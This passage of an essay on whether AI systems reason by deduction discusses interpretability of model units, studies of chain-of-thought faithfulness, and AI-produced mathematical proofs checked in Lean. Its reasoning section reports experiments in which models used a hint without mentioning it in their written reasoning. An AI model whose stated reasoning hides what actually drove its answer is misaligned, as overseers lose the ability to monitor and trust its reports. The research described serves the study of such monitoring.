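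Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish this view at OpenAI, rejected it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he examined the units of the language model Qwen3-32B, counting positive and negative activations separately. He estimated that about 90 per cent had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. He thinks a unit that seems to have unrelated jobs has usually grown from one job to the next. For example, a unit that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he now believes the unit for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share.

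Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford described the essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings is understood. These criticisms are compatible with Cammarata's figures, because a person could know nearly every word in a foreign-language book and still be unable to follow its argument.

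*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested how many units a model needs at once by switching off the less active units in 23 open models and measuring how much the predictions suffered. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest model has so many more units that it still needed about twenty times as many. Even if each unit has one clear job, a person may have to follow a very large number of them to understand why the model produced a single word.

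If Cammarata is right, the old argument from disabling a network's dog unit is weaker evidence about large networks than it seemed. But a unit for dogs would represent a concept, and a belief requires a proposition, such as that the dog is in the garden. Clean units would help researchers find the parts of a model's beliefs, but would not show that those parts form sentences.

### How far written reasoning can be trusted

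Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word a model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next word, so the steps can affect the answer. Someone who repeats "carry the three" during a long multiplication uses words in the same way. Claim 5, that the thought we can put into words is the reasoning itself, might therefore be truer of these models than of people.

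In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The answer often changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others, so the model sometimes relied on the written reasoning and sometimes would have reached the same answer without it.

A model's written reasoning can also omit what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of such cases on average, and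 DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. The reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than the reasoning that included it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

The experiment is a good test of whether a model's written reasoning is complete, but a weaker test of whether that reasoning has any effect. A model can easily use a hint without writing anything, but a long calculation may be harder to do that way. Researchers have more reason to trust written steps as a record of what a model is doing when it could not have solved the problem without them.

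The number of such problems is probably shrinking. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in November 2026 that models' ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text. The steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin were an early, very small example of this kind of reasoning. Claim 5 may become less true for more capable models.

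### Finding a proof and checking it

Mathematics is where one would most expect a machine to think by deduction. In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which implies that a wave can focus very sharply only briefly, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment. On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the conjecture in every dimension. Yang Liang (2026) reported on the Chinese site DoNews that the main step was to construct a new auxiliary equation. The next day OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

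A Lean proof reduces an argument to steps so basic that checking them requires no judgment. We can see how with the card problem. Let *h* be a proof that if there is a D, there is a 3, and let *hq* be a proof that there is no 3. The following line proves that there is no D:

*fun hp => hq (h hp)*

Lean treats a proof of "if p, then q" as a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, and a proof of "not q" as a function that turns any proof of q into a contradiction. The line takes a supposed proof *hp* that there is a D, uses *h* to turn it into a proof that there is a 3, and uses *hq* to turn that into a contradiction. Rips's program PSYCOP reaches the conclusion the same way. Lean only has to check that each piece is of the right kind to go into the next.

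In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes proposed the "Missouri program", which would check arguments without having to find them. Lean now does this for mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 a group of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, in about 13 million lines of code. By November they could do it in 30 hours. When the company Axiom Math formalised the tens of thousands of pages that make up the classification of finite simple groups, it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

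The checker comes about as close as any working machine to fitting claim 3, that thinking is deduction over stored sentences, because everything it accepts follows from explicit formulas by fixed rules. But the auxiliary equation came from the model, which had to choose which of the permitted steps to take. The Logic Theory Machine used heuristics to make this kind of choice. A network now makes it using methods it learned, and does so well enough to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve.

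The finder also makes mistakes that a theorem prover cannot. A program that added lines only by valid rules might fail to find a proof, but it would never produce an invalid one. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean proofs for 42 per cent of the 372. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean versions "could have issues".

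A proof checker such as Lean guarantees only the formal statement it is given. In December 2026 OpenAI refuted the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is also the same as that sphere for the purposes of calculus. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the claim in ordinary language, and the rules of inference do not help with that. The comparison is sometimes easy, as with one of OpenAI's October theorems, about the Riemann zeta function, whose formal statement is only nine lines long.

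A system can be extremely good at producing deductive arguments without being designed as a theorem prover. This is strong evidence that such competence does not require the kind of engine the logicists wanted to build. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the network, because training may have produced some general rules of inference there. The model also writes intermediate statements and works from them, so the model and its notes together may do a good deal of explicit deduction. Dennett thought of human logic as a learned skill too.

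Claim 4, that the body and the senses only deliver premises and carry out conclusions, fits language models surprisingly well. When engineers connect a model to the proof checker Lean, the model sends a proposed proof and receives the result, both as text. Engineers can replace the checker or add a web browser without rebuilding the network. The overcoat picture, which Dennett considered misleading for animals, describes this arrangement fairly well, except that the overcoat contains a trained network instead of a theorem prover.

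In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI described its October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still had to turn into understanding. One example involves the computer scientist Henry Yuen, who in 2016 proved a limit on how well players can do when they play many copies of a quantum game at once, but left a stronger version open. An OpenAI model later proved the stronger version. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because there was a Lean version, and was pleased that it began where his paper had stopped. He found the document OpenAI supplied about the model's reasoning interesting but opaque.
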